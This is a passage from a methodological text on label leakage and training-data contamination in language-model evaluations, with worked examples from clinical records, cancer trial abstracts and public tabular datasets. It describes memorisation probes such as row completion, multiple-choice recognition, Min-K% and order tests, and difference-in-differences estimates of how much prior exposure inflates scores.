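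Other fields can give the answer away because they are filled in after the event being predicted. Hospitals finalise diagnostic codes only after a patient leaves, yet *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* found models that use these codes to predict events during the same stay. Some codes nearly state the outcome, such as the code for brain death in a model that predicts death in hospital. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public collections of hospital records, come with explicit warnings against this use.

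Filtering by date catches many late fields but not all. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that daily progress notes can mention plans for discharge before it formally happens. Deleting the word "discharge" would still leave a line such as "daughter will drive her home on Friday". A hospital may legitimately use that line to forecast free beds, but the staff have already decided by then, so the model's accuracy does not show that it can predict the decision before they make it.

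The title of a scientific paper may state the result, as in "Drug X prolongs survival in lung cancer". A DOI, the permanent code of a published article, does not contain the trial's result, but a model that has memorised the article might still produce the result when the DOI is in the input. PubMed numbers, trial registration numbers and well-known trial acronyms carry the same risk.

In-context examples can leak as well. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) used language models to rate how far doctors shared decisions with families in recorded children's appointments. Two patients had two recordings each. The program that chose the labelled examples left out the recording under test but not the same patient's other recording, which affected 3 of 21 recordings. The team found a less visible leak in a second classifier trained on the language model's saved answers. For three of 19 held-out patients,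 the prompts behind some of those answers had included that patient's labels as examples. Examples should therefore come from patients other than the one being tested, and researchers should discard saved answers when the set of held-out patients changes.

### Listing the fields

The check starts with a list of everything in the prompt, including headings, file names and the order of the items. For each entry the researcher asks whether it would exist, with the same content, when someone needs the label. For the invented diabetes dataset, where the task is to foresee diabetes at a first visit, the list might look like this:

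| Field | When the clinic has it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Age, body mass index, fasting glucose | First visit | Keep |
| Mother had diabetes | First visit | Keep, if staff asked every patient then |
| Record number | First visit | Remove, because it could only help a model that remembers the file |
| Metformin started | After diagnosis | Remove |
| Number of clinic visits | End of the five years | Remove, because people with diabetes come more often |
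| HbA1c, missing for most patients | Varies | Check whether doctors ordered it only when they suspected diabetes |

The leaks in the last two rows are easy to overlook. A visit count can give the answer away, depending on when the visits were counted. The presence of an HbA1c value, whatever the value is, may reveal that a doctor suspected diabetes.

Which inputs are acceptable depends on the claim being tested. The results section of a trial abstract is legitimate input for sorting published trials into successes and failures, but not for forecasting a trial's outcome from its design.

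### One field alone, then fewer fields

Next, the researcher runs the model on each field alone, with the same instructions and test items, and compares the scores with the majority baseline. A high score is a reason to examine the field, but it doesn't prove that the field gives the answer away. Fasting glucose, for example, is a legitimate input and should predict diabetes reasonably well by itself. If "number of clinic visits" predicts diabetes better than glucose does, the researcher should find out why.

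The single-field test should use the same number of in-context examples as the real test. A zero-shot model has no basis for linking ward 7 to diabetes unless it has memorised the dataset, but a few-shot model might learn the link from the examples.

Fields can also give the answer away in combination. The dates of the first visit and the last blood test may each be useless for predicting the answer, while the interval between them shows who stayed under observation. Scoring each field separately doesn't detect this, so the researcher also needs an *ablation*, which removes part of the input to see how far accuracy falls.

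It is best to remove suspicious fields cumulatively. Suppose the input contains both "metformin started" and a diagnostic code, and the model scores 96%. Removing either one leaves the score at 96%, because the other still gives the answer away, but removing both might lower it to 78%. A researcher who put each field back before removing the next would conclude that neither mattered. Removing legitimate evidence also lowers accuracy, so researchers have to use the list, not the size of the drop, to judge whether a field is legitimate.

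With free text, the equivalent is to cut sections. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026), which also uses frozen models, removes everything in hospital discharge notes from the first heading such as "Discharge Diagnosis" onward. But it keeps the section on the hospital course, which normally describes what the doctors found and how they treated it. That section could still reveal the label if the label were the diagnosis.

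*MMRareBench* (2026), a test on rare diseases, removes titles, abstracts and conclusions, and for some tasks replaces the diagnosis and its synonyms with a marker. An automated audit then rejects about 30% of the candidate questions, some for remaining leaks and others for faults such as damaged images.

Replacing diagnostic terms with a marker can hint at the answer. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, trained a text classifier to pick the right diagnosis from 50 groups. It was right for 49.1% of the original case summaries and for 52.5% after a marker replaced the diagnostic terms. Presumably the marker's presence was a clue, since people writing case summaries name some diagnoses more readily than others. Deleting the terms did not have this effect, so deletion is safer.

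### Text by authors who knew the diagnosis

Removing the name of the disease may do little to hide the diagnosis if the writer already knew it and chose the details accordingly. Tests of medical AI often use discharge summaries rewritten as if the patient had just arrived. Zhu and colleagues produced such summaries for emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV and compared them with a version built mainly from what the hospital had on arrival, such as the main complaint, vital signs and past illnesses.

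Four fairly small open models classified each version of 1,053 cases into one of the 50 diagnostic groups. Their average accuracy was 25.4% on the arrival version, 39.7% on the rewritten summaries and 45.3% on the history section of the discharge summary. Deleting diagnostic terms from every version lowered the scores to 21.4%, 36.1% and 41.7%, but the gaps stayed about the same. Differences in style explain little of the gaps, because rewriting the arrival version as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. The gaps were slightly smaller in another 1,091 patients.

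A filter for disease names would not remove the effect of hindsight, because the most useful words for the text classifier included symptoms and synonyms, such as "melena" (black stools) for bleeding in the gut. The main weakness of the comparison is that MIMIC-IV has no notes of what patients told the emergency doctor. A patient might well have reported black stools on arrival, so the arrival version leaves out legitimate evidence along with the hindsight. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gaps of 14 and 20 points as upper limits on the effect of hindsight, which could be much smaller.

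### Editing the decisive evidence

Counterfactual inputs change a piece of evidence to test whether the model's answer follows it, whereas ablation tests how well the model does without it. In a trial abstract, "significantly prolonged survival (P = .003)" might become "did not significantly prolong survival (P = .41)". The conclusion also has to change, as does the title if it states the result, so that the abstract doesn't contradict itself. Everything else stays the same, including any field suspected of giving the answer away. If the researcher lowers patient 412's glucose to 82, leaves "metformin started = yes" in place and still gets "yes", the model is probably basing its answer on the drug.

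*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, Koechli and colleagues, 2026) combined ablation with this kind of editing. It used 250 randomised cancer trials published in seven major journals between 2005 and 2023. Each trial compared two groups and had one primary endpoint, the outcome the investigators had named in advance as the main test. Two of the researchers had already labelled each trial positive if it met that endpoint and negative otherwise, consulting the full text or protocol where the abstract was unclear. Of the 250 trials, 146 were positive, so always answering "positive" gives an accuracy of 0.584.

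GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered with one word, without examples or web search. Each model was given every trial in five forms: title and abstract, title alone, DOI alone, an abstract with the outcome reversed, and the reversed abstract with the original DOI. For the reversed abstracts, the correct label is the opposite of the trial's real label. The table gives accuracy with 95% intervals.

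| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 (0.94–0.99) | 0.96 (0.94–0.99) | 0.97 (0.95–0.99) |
| Title alone | 0.82 (0.78–0.87) | 0.88 (0.84–0.92) | 0.79 (0.74–0.84) |
| DOI alone | 0.67 (0.61–0.73) | 0.63 (0.57–0.69) | 0.63 (0.57–0.69) |
| Reversed title and abstract | 0.99 (0.98–1.00) | 0.98 (0.96–1.00) | 0.96 (0.94–0.99) |
| Reversed, with original DOI | 0.99 (0.97–1.00) | 0.97 (0.94–0.99) | 0.95 (0.92–0.98) |

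The models scored 0.79 to 0.88 from titles alone, which is surprisingly high because few titles stated the result outright. The team had to change only 13 of the 250 titles to reverse the outcomes. Someone who knew the results of those 13 trials and guessed "positive" for the rest would score between 0.58 and 0.64, depending on how many of the 13 were negative. The models' higher scores may come from hints in the wording, training data on which treatments work, or memorised results of famous trials, and this test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

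The DOI alone gave all three models some information, even though the intervals for Gemini and Claude include the majority baseline of 0.584 and only GPT-5.2's lies above it. A model that learned nothing from the DOI would answer "positive" equally often for positive and negative trials. Gemini answered "positive" for 55% of the positive trials and 25% of the negative ones, Claude for 63% and 37%, and GPT-5.2 for 76% and 45%. Each of these gaps is at least four standard errors wide. Gemini's accuracy was low partly because it answered "negative" too often.

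That information may come from the journal and year, which a DOI can reveal, rather than from memory of the trial. Some journals or years may have more positive trials than others. Windisch and colleagues suggest swapping DOIs between trials and inventing DOIs that match the real ones in publisher and year. If a model scores as well with the invented DOIs as with the real ones, the journal and year explain its score. If it scores well only with the real DOIs, memory of the article is the more likely explanation.

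When the abstract contradicted the real outcome, all three models nearly always followed the abstract. Adding the original DOI lowered accuracy by about one point for Gemini and Claude. The team interprets this as the DOI occasionally influencing the answer, but the evidence is weak. Gemini's drop came mainly from about four more mistakes among the 104 trials whose abstracts had been edited to report a positive result. The models ran at their default settings, so a few changed answers could be ordinary variation between runs.

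### Why following the text does not rule out memory

The experiment suggests that an explicit statement in the abstract outweighs whatever the model remembers about the trial, but it doesn't show that the models made no use of memory. Imagine a model that adds up points for and against "positive", where a clear statement of the result counts for 5 points and a memory of the trial counts for 2. For a positive trial with a reversed abstract, the total is −5 + 2 = −3, so the model answers "negative", as the text says. If the reversed abstract is vague and counts for only 1 point against, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, and the model answers "positive" because of its memory. Real models may not work this way, but one that did would pass the reversal test whenever the abstract was clear and still depend on memory when it was vague.

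A better test for memory is to delete every sentence that reports an outcome and keep the title, background and methods. Accuracy above the baseline would then have to come from hints in the design, knowledge of the treatments, or memory. Trials from after the training cutoff could help separate memory from the other two.

The reversal test also provides little evidence about how models handle abstracts that don't state the trial's overall result. An abstract might report five outcomes without naming the primary one, or give an effect and its interval with no verdict. The edits made the overall result explicit, and in every trial the team changed both the results and the conclusions. This may be why GPT-5.2 scored higher on the reversed abstracts (0.99) than on the real ones (0.96). The experiment shows that the models can find and follow a stated result, which is enough for sorting clearly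 written abstracts. To test whether a model can judge a trial's evidence, a researcher would have to remove the stated verdict and leave only the numbers.

### Replacing the paper with its number

In genetics, Queen and colleagues tried a similar ablation on another of their tasks. The model receives a genetic variant, a disease, the experts' guidelines and a paper, and must choose the code for the kind of evidence the paper provides. Each code has a direction ("pathogenic", meaning disease-causing, or "benign"), a strength and a specific type. They replaced the full paper with its PubMed number, and then with a random PubMed number. The scores below are precision, the share of the model's chosen codes that matched the experts'.

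| Input | Direction: GPT-4o | Direction: Llama 4 | Direction: o4-mini | Exact code: GPT-4o | Exact code: Llama 4 | Exact code: o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 0.861 | 0.837 | 0.743 | 0.383 | 0.361 | 0.420 |
| Correct number | 0.841 | 0.754 | 0.876 | 0.152 | 0.189 | 0.238 |
| Random number | 0.462 | 0.767 | 0.851 | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.196 |

Removing the paper hardly changed the scores for direction, and o4-mini did better without it, so a high score for direction is no evidence that a model used the paper. The prompt still named the variant and the disease, and the models may have learned how experts classify the variant. They may also have favoured "pathogenic" regardless of the variant. Random guessing scores 0.524, but a majority baseline would be a better comparison because it would show what a model could score by always giving that answer.

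Predicting the exact code did depend on the paper, since precision fell by roughly half or more without it. But o4-mini still reached a precision of 0.196 when a random number replaced the paper, compared with 0.420 with the paper and 0.038 for random guessing. Nearly half of its precision therefore required neither the paper nor a correct reference to it.

Comparing the correct number with a random one tests whether the number itself helps the model recall the paper. The differences are small for Llama 4 and o4-mini, at most five points for the exact code. They are large for GPT-4o, which scored 0.841 for direction with the correct number and 0.462 with a random one. This suggests that it associated some of the numbers with their papers. But 0.462 is worse than random guessing, so the random numbers may have pushed GPT-4o towards wrong answers, and the difference probably overstates how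 much the correct ones helped.

Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) instead added text in *IDRBench*. Their task was to classify pairs of papers by whether combining them would make a promising interdisciplinary project. On 200 examples, they compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, using titles and abstracts as input and then using the full papers.

| Input | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
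|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.734 | 0.683 | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.795 |
| Full paper | 0.723 | 0.699 | 0.732 | 0.739 | 0.723 |

The similar scores need not support the team's view that the models had already seen the papers in training. The abstracts may contain everything the task requires, in which case a model that had never seen the papers would show the same pattern. Four of the five models did slightly worse with the full papers, perhaps because the extra text made the task harder. The sample is also small for this purpose. If it kept the benchmark's ratio of about one positive to ten negatives, it had only about 18 positive examples, and changing a few answers could move F1 by several points.

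The comparison shows that these models gained little from the full text on this task, which helps anyone deciding how much text to pay for. A test for memory has to remove information that the model could recover only by remembering it.

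## Testing whether the model has memorised the dataset

Editing or removing evidence shows how a model uses its input, but it only indirectly tests whether the model remembers the dataset. To test for memory, researchers use *probes*, which are queries about the dataset itself rather than requests to label an item. Many evaluations omit this step. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers on language models for tables, all using public datasets, and found no contamination test in any of them.

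Memorisation tests range from a question typed into a chat window to methods that require the probability the model assigns to every word in a text. All of them should be run with web search and other tools switched off.

### Asking the model to continue the file

The easiest test is to ask a model whether it has seen a dataset, but the answer is unreliable. In an early paper, Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the column names of FICO, a table of data on credit applicants that people can download only after accepting a usage agreement. In an ordinary chat, GPT-4 replied that it had never seen the data. When the prompt included worked examples from other datasets, it listed the columns correctly.

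Column names also appear in documentation and papers, so a model can reproduce them without having memorised any rows. Bordt and colleagues designed four completion tests in 2024 to check for memorised rows. Most public tables circulate as text files with a fixed row order, so a model that has memorised one should be able to continue it.

In the header test, the model receives the first few rows of the file and has to write the next ones. It passes if it reproduces at least the next row exactly. The row completion test instead starts at random places in the file and counts how many next rows the model reproduces exactly. In the feature completion test, the model has to fill in a missing value in a row, from a column where most values are different, such as passengers' names. In the first token test, the model has to give only the first token of the next row (a *token* is a word, part of a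 word or a few digits that the model processes as one unit). This score should be compared with simple guessing, because many rows start alike.

GPT-4's results differed sharply between tables:

| Table | Next row correct | Missing value correct | Column of the missing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 | Name |
| Diabetes patients | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 | Diabetes pedigree score |
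| Wine samples | 84 of 164 | 131 of 178 | Malic acid |
| Adult (US census incomes) | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | Census weight |
| FICO credit applicants | 2 of 250 | 14 of 250 | Months since oldest account |

GPT-4 passed the header test on Adult even though it could not complete any rows from elsewhere in the file. The first rows of a popular table appear in many tutorials, so a model can memorise those and none of the tens of thousands that follow. Passing the header test is good evidence that the model was trained on part of the file, but the researcher still needs to test the rows used in the evaluation.

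Feature completion is the closest of the four tests to zero-shot classification, since the model is given the rest of the row and must fill in one value. On the diabetes table, GPT-4 filled in 97% of the missing values but could write only 32% of the next rows. A researcher who ran only the row test would have badly underestimated how much it remembered. The label column is a poor choice for this test, because a model guessing between "yes" and "no" will often be right.

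### Why success proves more than failure

The diabetes pedigree score summarises a patient's family history as a number with three decimals. About two-thirds of its values are unique, and the other columns do not determine it. Even a guesser with a one-in-20 chance on each value would get only 12 or 13 of 250 right on average. GPT-4 got 243 right, which is very strong evidence that it had seen these values in training.

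This argument works only if the values are hard to guess. One of the FICO rows that the model completed correctly contains only the number −9, and the table has many duplicates of it. The Iris table of flower measurements has many nearly identical rows, so a model can get some of them right by luck. Bordt and colleagues therefore judged each count against the variability of the table instead of setting one pass mark for all tables.

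Realistic rows are much weaker evidence of memorisation than exact ones. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o recovered the column names of a heart disease table and produced realistic rows, and treats this as memorisation. Unusual column names such as "ST_Slope" suggest that GPT-4o's training data included the table or a description of it. But a model can generate realistic patients from general information about typical ages and blood pressures, so the rows count as memorised only if they match rows in the file.

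A model can fail these tests even if its training data included the dataset. The prompt may not bring out what the model has memorised, the developer may have added filters against reproducing training text, or the model may have memorised a row only approximately. If a model completes none of 250 rows correctly, the 95% upper limit is about 1.2% (from 1 − 0.05<sup>1/250</sup>), but this limit applies only to the share of rows that the model can recite in response to that prompt. The *power* of completion tests, meaning their chance of detecting memorisation that is present, is unknown.

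Results also vary widely between models. When Silvestri and colleagues repeated the row completion test on Iris with newer open-weight models, Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 rows and Llama-8B only five.

### Letting the model recognise the answer

Recognising a row is easier than reciting it, so multiple-choice questions can detect weaker memorisation. For each table, Silvestri and colleagues wrote 200 *completion* questions and 200 *existence* questions, each with five options. A completion question hides about a fifth of the values in a row, and the options are different ways to fill them in. In an existence question, the options are whole rows, one real and four with some values replaced. The team preferred rows with rare combinations of values, which are harder to guess. They never hid the label column, so a good score is evidence that the model has memorised the features but does not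 show that it has memorised the labels.

Each question comes in four versions. The *real* version uses the table as it is. The *resampled* version draws each column separately, which keeps the typical values in each column but not the relationships between columns. The *obfuscated* version hides the names of the dataset, columns and categories but keeps the numbers. The *swapped* version exchanges categories within each column and reverses the order of the numbers, so that the highest becomes the lowest.

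The team counts a table as contaminated for a model if the model beats random guessing on the real version. By this rule, Titanic, Adult, Iris and a table of credit card customers were each contaminated for at least four of the six models. The other four public tables, and a synthetic table the team made as a control, were not contaminated for any model. Adult is the most striking case, because no model had reproduced a single row or missing value from it in the team's own run of the completion tests. On the multiple-choice completion questions, the six models scored between 44% and 72%.

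The largest model, Llama 70B, had these scores on completion questions, where random guessing gives 0.20:

| Table | Real | Resampled | Swapped | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Titanic | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Iris | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Credit card customers | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes patients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.42 |

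### Seventy correct answers out of 250

Suppose a model answers 70 of 250 five-option questions correctly. Random guessing would give 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √(250 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 6.3. The chance of getting 70 or more by guessing is about 0.0015, so the model almost certainly has some information that helps it choose the right answers. The 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 22.8% to 33.9%.

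It is better to test the model's score directly against the 20% expected from guessing than to compare it with a simulated random guesser. Silvestri and colleagues use a simulated guesser and the McNemar test, with a threshold of 0.01. A typical guesser would correctly answer 14 of the 70 questions the model got right and 36 of the 180 it got wrong. That leaves 56 questions that only the model got right and 36 that only the guesser got right, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.024. The model's score would usually miss the threshold, because the comparison adds the random variation in the guesser's score to that in the model's.

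Even the direct test can miss a modest amount of memorisation. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the rows and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8*m*. With 250 questions, it needs at least 66 correct answers for the result to be significant at the 0.01 level. A model that has memorised 6% of the rows would reach that about a third of the time, and one that has memorised 12.5% about 90% of the time. Asking more questions makes the test more sensitive, provided the table has enough rows.

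### Exposure, or only typical values?

A score above chance need not come from having seen the rows. Bordt and colleagues point out that a model can also complete a row using patterns it learned from the table, knowledge from similar datasets, or a general ability to make predictions.

Someone who has never seen the data could easily answer one of the sample questions from Adult. It describes a married man with a professional degree who works 67 hours a week and earns more than $50,000, and asks for his occupation, age and capital loss. In the correct option, he is a 39-year-old professional. In the others, he is either an 82-year-old clerk or a farming or fishing worker aged 84, 37 or 62.

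Silvestri and colleagues use two informed guessing baselines to allow for knowledge of typical values. One multiplies the frequencies of each option's values in their columns and picks the option with the highest product. The other chooses at random but favours the likelier options. On Adult, no model significantly beat either baseline on completion questions, so knowledge of common values could account for their scores. On Titanic, four of the six models beat at least one baseline, which is better evidence of more specific knowledge.

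Suppose the model gets 70 answers right and the frequency baseline gets 66. If only the model is right on 30 questions and only the baseline is right on 26, the one-sided *p*-value is about 0.34. The model beats chance, but the result gives no reason to think it knows more than the typical values.

The resampled version serves a similar purpose. On Titanic, Llama 70B scored 0.54 on the resampled version and 0.57 on the real one, so typical values explain most of its advantage. On the swapped version it fell to 0.12, below chance, probably because it kept choosing values that are common in the real table. On Adult, it dropped from 0.72 on the real version to 0.57 on the resampled one. That drop could come from memory of real rows or from common sense about which values go together, because resampling also breaks those links.

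The credit table shows how links between columns can mislead. It lists each customer's bills for six consecutive months, which tend to be similar, so a model can often estimate a missing bill from the others. This may be why Llama 70B did better on the obfuscated version than on the real one. Llama 70B also scored 0.42 on the obfuscated diabetes table, compared with 0.18 on the real one. Memory of the file can hardly explain why hiding the names would help, so the questions must have contained other clues.

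The number of hidden columns also affects the outcome of the test. Hiding half of the columns in the credit table instead of a fifth lowered Qwen-14B's score from 0.69 to 0.20, which turned a clear positive into a null result. Researchers should try more than one setting and report them all.

A similar table from after the training cutoff is a better control than resampling because it keeps realistic relationships between columns. For Adult, Bordt and colleagues took such a table, ACS Income, from a 2022 US survey. If a model does as well on the new table as on the old one, general knowledge is enough to explain its score. *Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data* (Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen, 2025) used a thyroid cancer table as the same kind of control. The table came out long after the cutoffs of all 15 models tested, and none showed any knowledge of it.

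Ronval and colleagues also ran a simpler test, asking models whether a row was genuine or had one value replaced with a value from another row. Averaged over all the tables, Gemini 1.5 was right 70% of the time and GPT-4o 60%, while most of the open models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. A replaced value can make a row implausible, which a model could notice without having memorised the table, so this test needs the same kind of control.

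### Removing every example of one class

Garnelo and Czarnecki published a different probe in August 2026 and ran it on Claude Opus 4.6. They remove all rows of one class from the labelled examples and ask the model to label those rows. For example, if a table has wines of types 0, 1 and 2, the labelled examples are all of types 0 and 1, and the wines to be labelled are all of type 2. A method that learns only from the prompt has never seen the label 2, so it must score zero, as all eight conventional classifiers in the study did.

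Claude labelled nearly all the removed rows correctly in Iris and in a table of breast tumours, and a large share of them in Wine and in a table of genuine and forged banknotes. Garnelo and Czarnecki took this as direct evidence of memorisation and excluded the four datasets from their later experiments.

Domain knowledge could produce the same result if the columns have meaningful names. If every labelled patient in a prompt is healthy, a model asked to label patients with a fasting glucose of 180 could still answer "diabetes" from ordinary medical knowledge. This is much less likely with Garnelo and Czarnecki's tables, which have numbers as column headings. Claude would have to recognise the dataset from its values, which would itself be a sign that it had seen the dataset before.

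A model might also find the missing label by elimination. The study's standard prompt describes labels as whole numbers starting from 0 and mentions classes 0 and 1. If the probe used the same wording, a model that saw only examples of class 0, followed by rows that looked quite different, could reasonably answer 1. Elimination would work best when classes are easy to tell apart, as they are in all four recovered datasets. The study's two synthetic tables are poor controls because their points are spread evenly with no gap between the classes, so the removed rows do not stand out. Elimination seems less likely for the tumour table, which has 30 columns, because Claude generally learned little from tables that wide.

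A researcher could reduce the problem by removing two classes at once. Elimination would then show that a row belongs to one of the missing classes, but not which one. The researcher should also run the probe on a recent dataset with equally distinct classes. If the model scores well above zero there, it does not need memory to succeed.

A score of zero is also hard to interpret, because the examples in the prompt push the model towards the labels they contain. It may output those labels even if it has memorised the correct ones.

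### Probes for abstracts and other text

The main probes for text measure how well the model predicts it. Training on a text usually raises the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, and *likelihood tests* measure this effect. These tests need the probability of every token in a text the researcher supplies. Many companies do not provide these probabilities, even if they provide them for the model's own answers.

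Min-K%, a method from 2023, scores a text by the average log-probability of the K% of its tokens that the model finds least probable. Common phrases such as "patients were randomised" are predictable whether or not the model has seen the abstract, but an unusual drug name or a survival time of 14.3 months is hard to predict unless the model has seen it. In a text of ten tokens with K = 20, the score uses the two least probable tokens. If their probabilities are 0.05 and 0.10, the score is (−3.0 − 2.3)/2 = −2.65. If they are 0.001 and 0.02, it is −5.4. A higher score is a sign that the model may have trained on the text, but it could also mean that the text is more predictable.

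In 2023, Oren and colleagues proposed a test that uses the order of the items. If the order of a benchmark file is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to give the highest probability to the published order than to any other. The researcher measures the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then repeats the measurement for many random shuffles of the items. If the published order scores higher than all of 99 shuffles, the *p*-value is 1/100. This test also needs token probabilities, and it fails if the order has a meaning. For example, Iris is sorted by species, so a model could give the original order a higher probability without having seen the file.

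The order test detects whether a model was trained on the benchmark file, but not whether it was trained on the individual items. The result would be negative for a model trained on every abstract in a test set if the abstracts came from the journals' websites, where they never appear in the benchmark's order.

*Output peakedness* is a test for memorisation that doesn't need token probabilities. It relies on the idea that a model that has memorised an answer may keep repeating it almost word for word, even when its settings allow for variety. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, used this test on 500 difficult medical questions from public datasets. For each question, they generated one answer from the likeliest tokens and 50 answers with some randomness. They flagged the question if more than 1% of the 50 differed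 from the first answer by at most 5% of its length. One answer out of 50 is 2%, so a single near-copy was enough.

This method flagged 25.2% of the questions for MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, 11.8% for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.4% for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o3, whose temperature users cannot change. The method does not work for one-word labels, because a model that gives "yes" a high probability will repeat that answer whether or not the question was in its training data.

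### How reliable these tests are for text

*Membership inference* means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public, so the right answers are known. The best methods had a ranking score of 0.68, where 0.5 is what guessing would score. Min-K% scored 0.66 and peakedness scored 0.52.

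A score of 0.68 is too low to judge whether the model has seen a particular text. If the scores of seen and unseen texts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the unseen texts would catch only about 16% of the seen ones.

The results depend on the kind of text. For academic papers, the methods averaged 0.52, barely better than guessing. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the better methods averaged 0.88. Most of the academic papers had appeared only about once in the training data, but web pages that had appeared nine times were also hard to detect, so repetition does not explain the whole pattern. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that it is often unclear whether a natural-language text counts as part of the training data, because an unseen text may share long passages with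 that data and a seen text may have been reworded since. Trial abstracts have this problem because registries, reviews and press releases repeat parts of them.

Older studies often reported better detection because the texts the model had seen in training differed in other ways from those it had not. Some compared Wikipedia pages from before 2017 with pages from after 2023, so a method could succeed by detecting a page's age. Shi and colleagues matched the two groups on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. When they dropped the matching, one method's score changed by 0.42. The changes went in both directions, so a poorly matched comparison can also hide memorisation.

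In principle, a researcher could combine many weak signals by comparing the average score of 200 test abstracts with that of 200 abstracts that the model cannot have seen. Even a small difference caused by memorisation would then show up clearly, but so would one caused by topic, date or style. To check for this, the researcher can train a simple classifier on word counts, without using the language model, to separate the two groups. If it succeeds, the groups are not well matched. On the matched texts in *OLMo-Detect*, such a classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.52.

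Specialised table models, which often serve as baselines, can also memorise data. In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Capano and Böhler trained such a model further on known rows and then gave it multiple-choice questions with no useful patterns in the prompt. They found signs of memorisation in eight of ten tasks, with detection scores of up to 0.67, but the signs largely disappeared under realistic training conditions.

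When the training data are public, searching them is more informative than any of these probes. Shi and colleagues used a search index to look for 13-token sequences from each candidate text, and accepted a text as unseen only if fewer than 20% of its sequences were found. Such a search finds exact copies and long shared passages but can miss paraphrases.

### Choosing a probe

The choice of test depends mainly on what the model's provider makes available and on the form of the data. In the table, "text answers" means that the researcher can send prompts and read the replies, which is possible with nearly every model.

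| Access to the model | Data | Suitable probe | What a null result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Public table with a fixed row order | Header test, then row completion | The model did not recite rows for this prompt, but it may recognise them |
| Text answers | Table with a column of mostly unique values | Feature completion | The model may still know the labels or the dataset's patterns |
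| Text answers | Table without such a column | Multiple-choice questions, with a frequency baseline and a newer table as control | With 250 questions, the test would usually miss a model that remembers 6% of the rows |
| Text answers | Table with distinct classes, preferably three or more | Held-out classes, with a recent dataset as control | The model may know the labels but follow the examples in the prompt |
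| Text answers and control of temperature | Questions with long answers | Output peakedness | Very little, since the method is close to guessing on matched texts |
| Probabilities for supplied text | Benchmark file in arbitrary order | Order test | The model may have seen the items separately or in another order |
| Probabilities for supplied text | Separate abstracts or papers | Min-K% or a similar score, with matched unseen texts | Almost nothing for academic papers |
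| Searchable training data | Any text or table | Search for the items and their labels | No close copy turned up, but paraphrases may exist |

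## Measuring how much prior exposure raised the score

A positive probe shows that a model has seen a dataset, but not how much this raised its accuracy. Sometimes the effect is too small to notice. GPT-4 could recite the opening rows of the Adult census table, yet its accuracy stayed at 81% when Bordt and colleagues altered the values slightly to make the rows harder to recognise. The same changes to the Titanic passenger list lowered its accuracy from 96% to 82%.

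To measure how much prior exposure raised a model's score, a researcher needs to know what the same model would have scored if it had never seen the test data. Suppose a model saw 30% of the test items in training, and this raised its accuracy on those items from 80% to 95%. Its overall score is then 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points too high. Probes can help estimate the 30%, but finding the 15 points would require a second version of the model, trained without those items, which normally doesn't exist. Researchers therefore approximate the missing score by testing the model on newer data, disguising the old data, or deliberately training a model on test items.

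### Comparing old and new data

If exposure raises scores, a model should do better on datasets from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Li and Flanigan made this comparison for few-shot prompts in 2024. The difficulty is that the newer datasets may simply be harder. Suppose a model labels 90% of the old rows correctly and 80% of the new ones, while a conventional classifier, trained on each dataset in turn, scores 85% and 79%. The classifier's drop suggests that the new data are about six points harder, which leaves four points for exposure. In general, the corrected estimate is

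> (model − baseline on old data) − (model − baseline on new data),

which here gives (90 − 85) − (80 − 79) = 4. Economists call this a *difference-in-differences* estimate.

The estimate assumes that, without exposure, the gap between the model and the baseline would have been the same on old and new data. This assumption can easily fail, because informative column names help the language model more, while having many rows to train on helps the trained classifier more. If the old tables have clearer names or fewer rows than the new ones, the estimate will show an exposure effect that isn't there. Scores near 100% or near chance also leave little room for a gap.

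The baseline should be a classifier trained from scratch, which cannot have seen the test rows. Subtracting the majority baseline corrects only for uneven classes. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* makes good use of that correction on Tabula-8B, a language model fine-tuned on tables, which did no better than the majority baseline on 65 of 165 datasets. But two tables that each have 60% of rows in the larger class can differ greatly in difficulty, and the majority baseline is 60% accuracy for both.

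The subtraction is impossible without a baseline for both periods. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the closing values of the NASDAQ share index for 20 days and asked for the next one. Its typical error was 0.07% in 2020, before the cutoff, and 1.30% in 2022, after it. Repeating the previous day's value gave an error of 1.20% in 2022, but the paper doesn't report this baseline for 2020. Memory is still the obvious explanation, because share prices swung widely in 2020 and nobody can forecast an index to within 0.07%.

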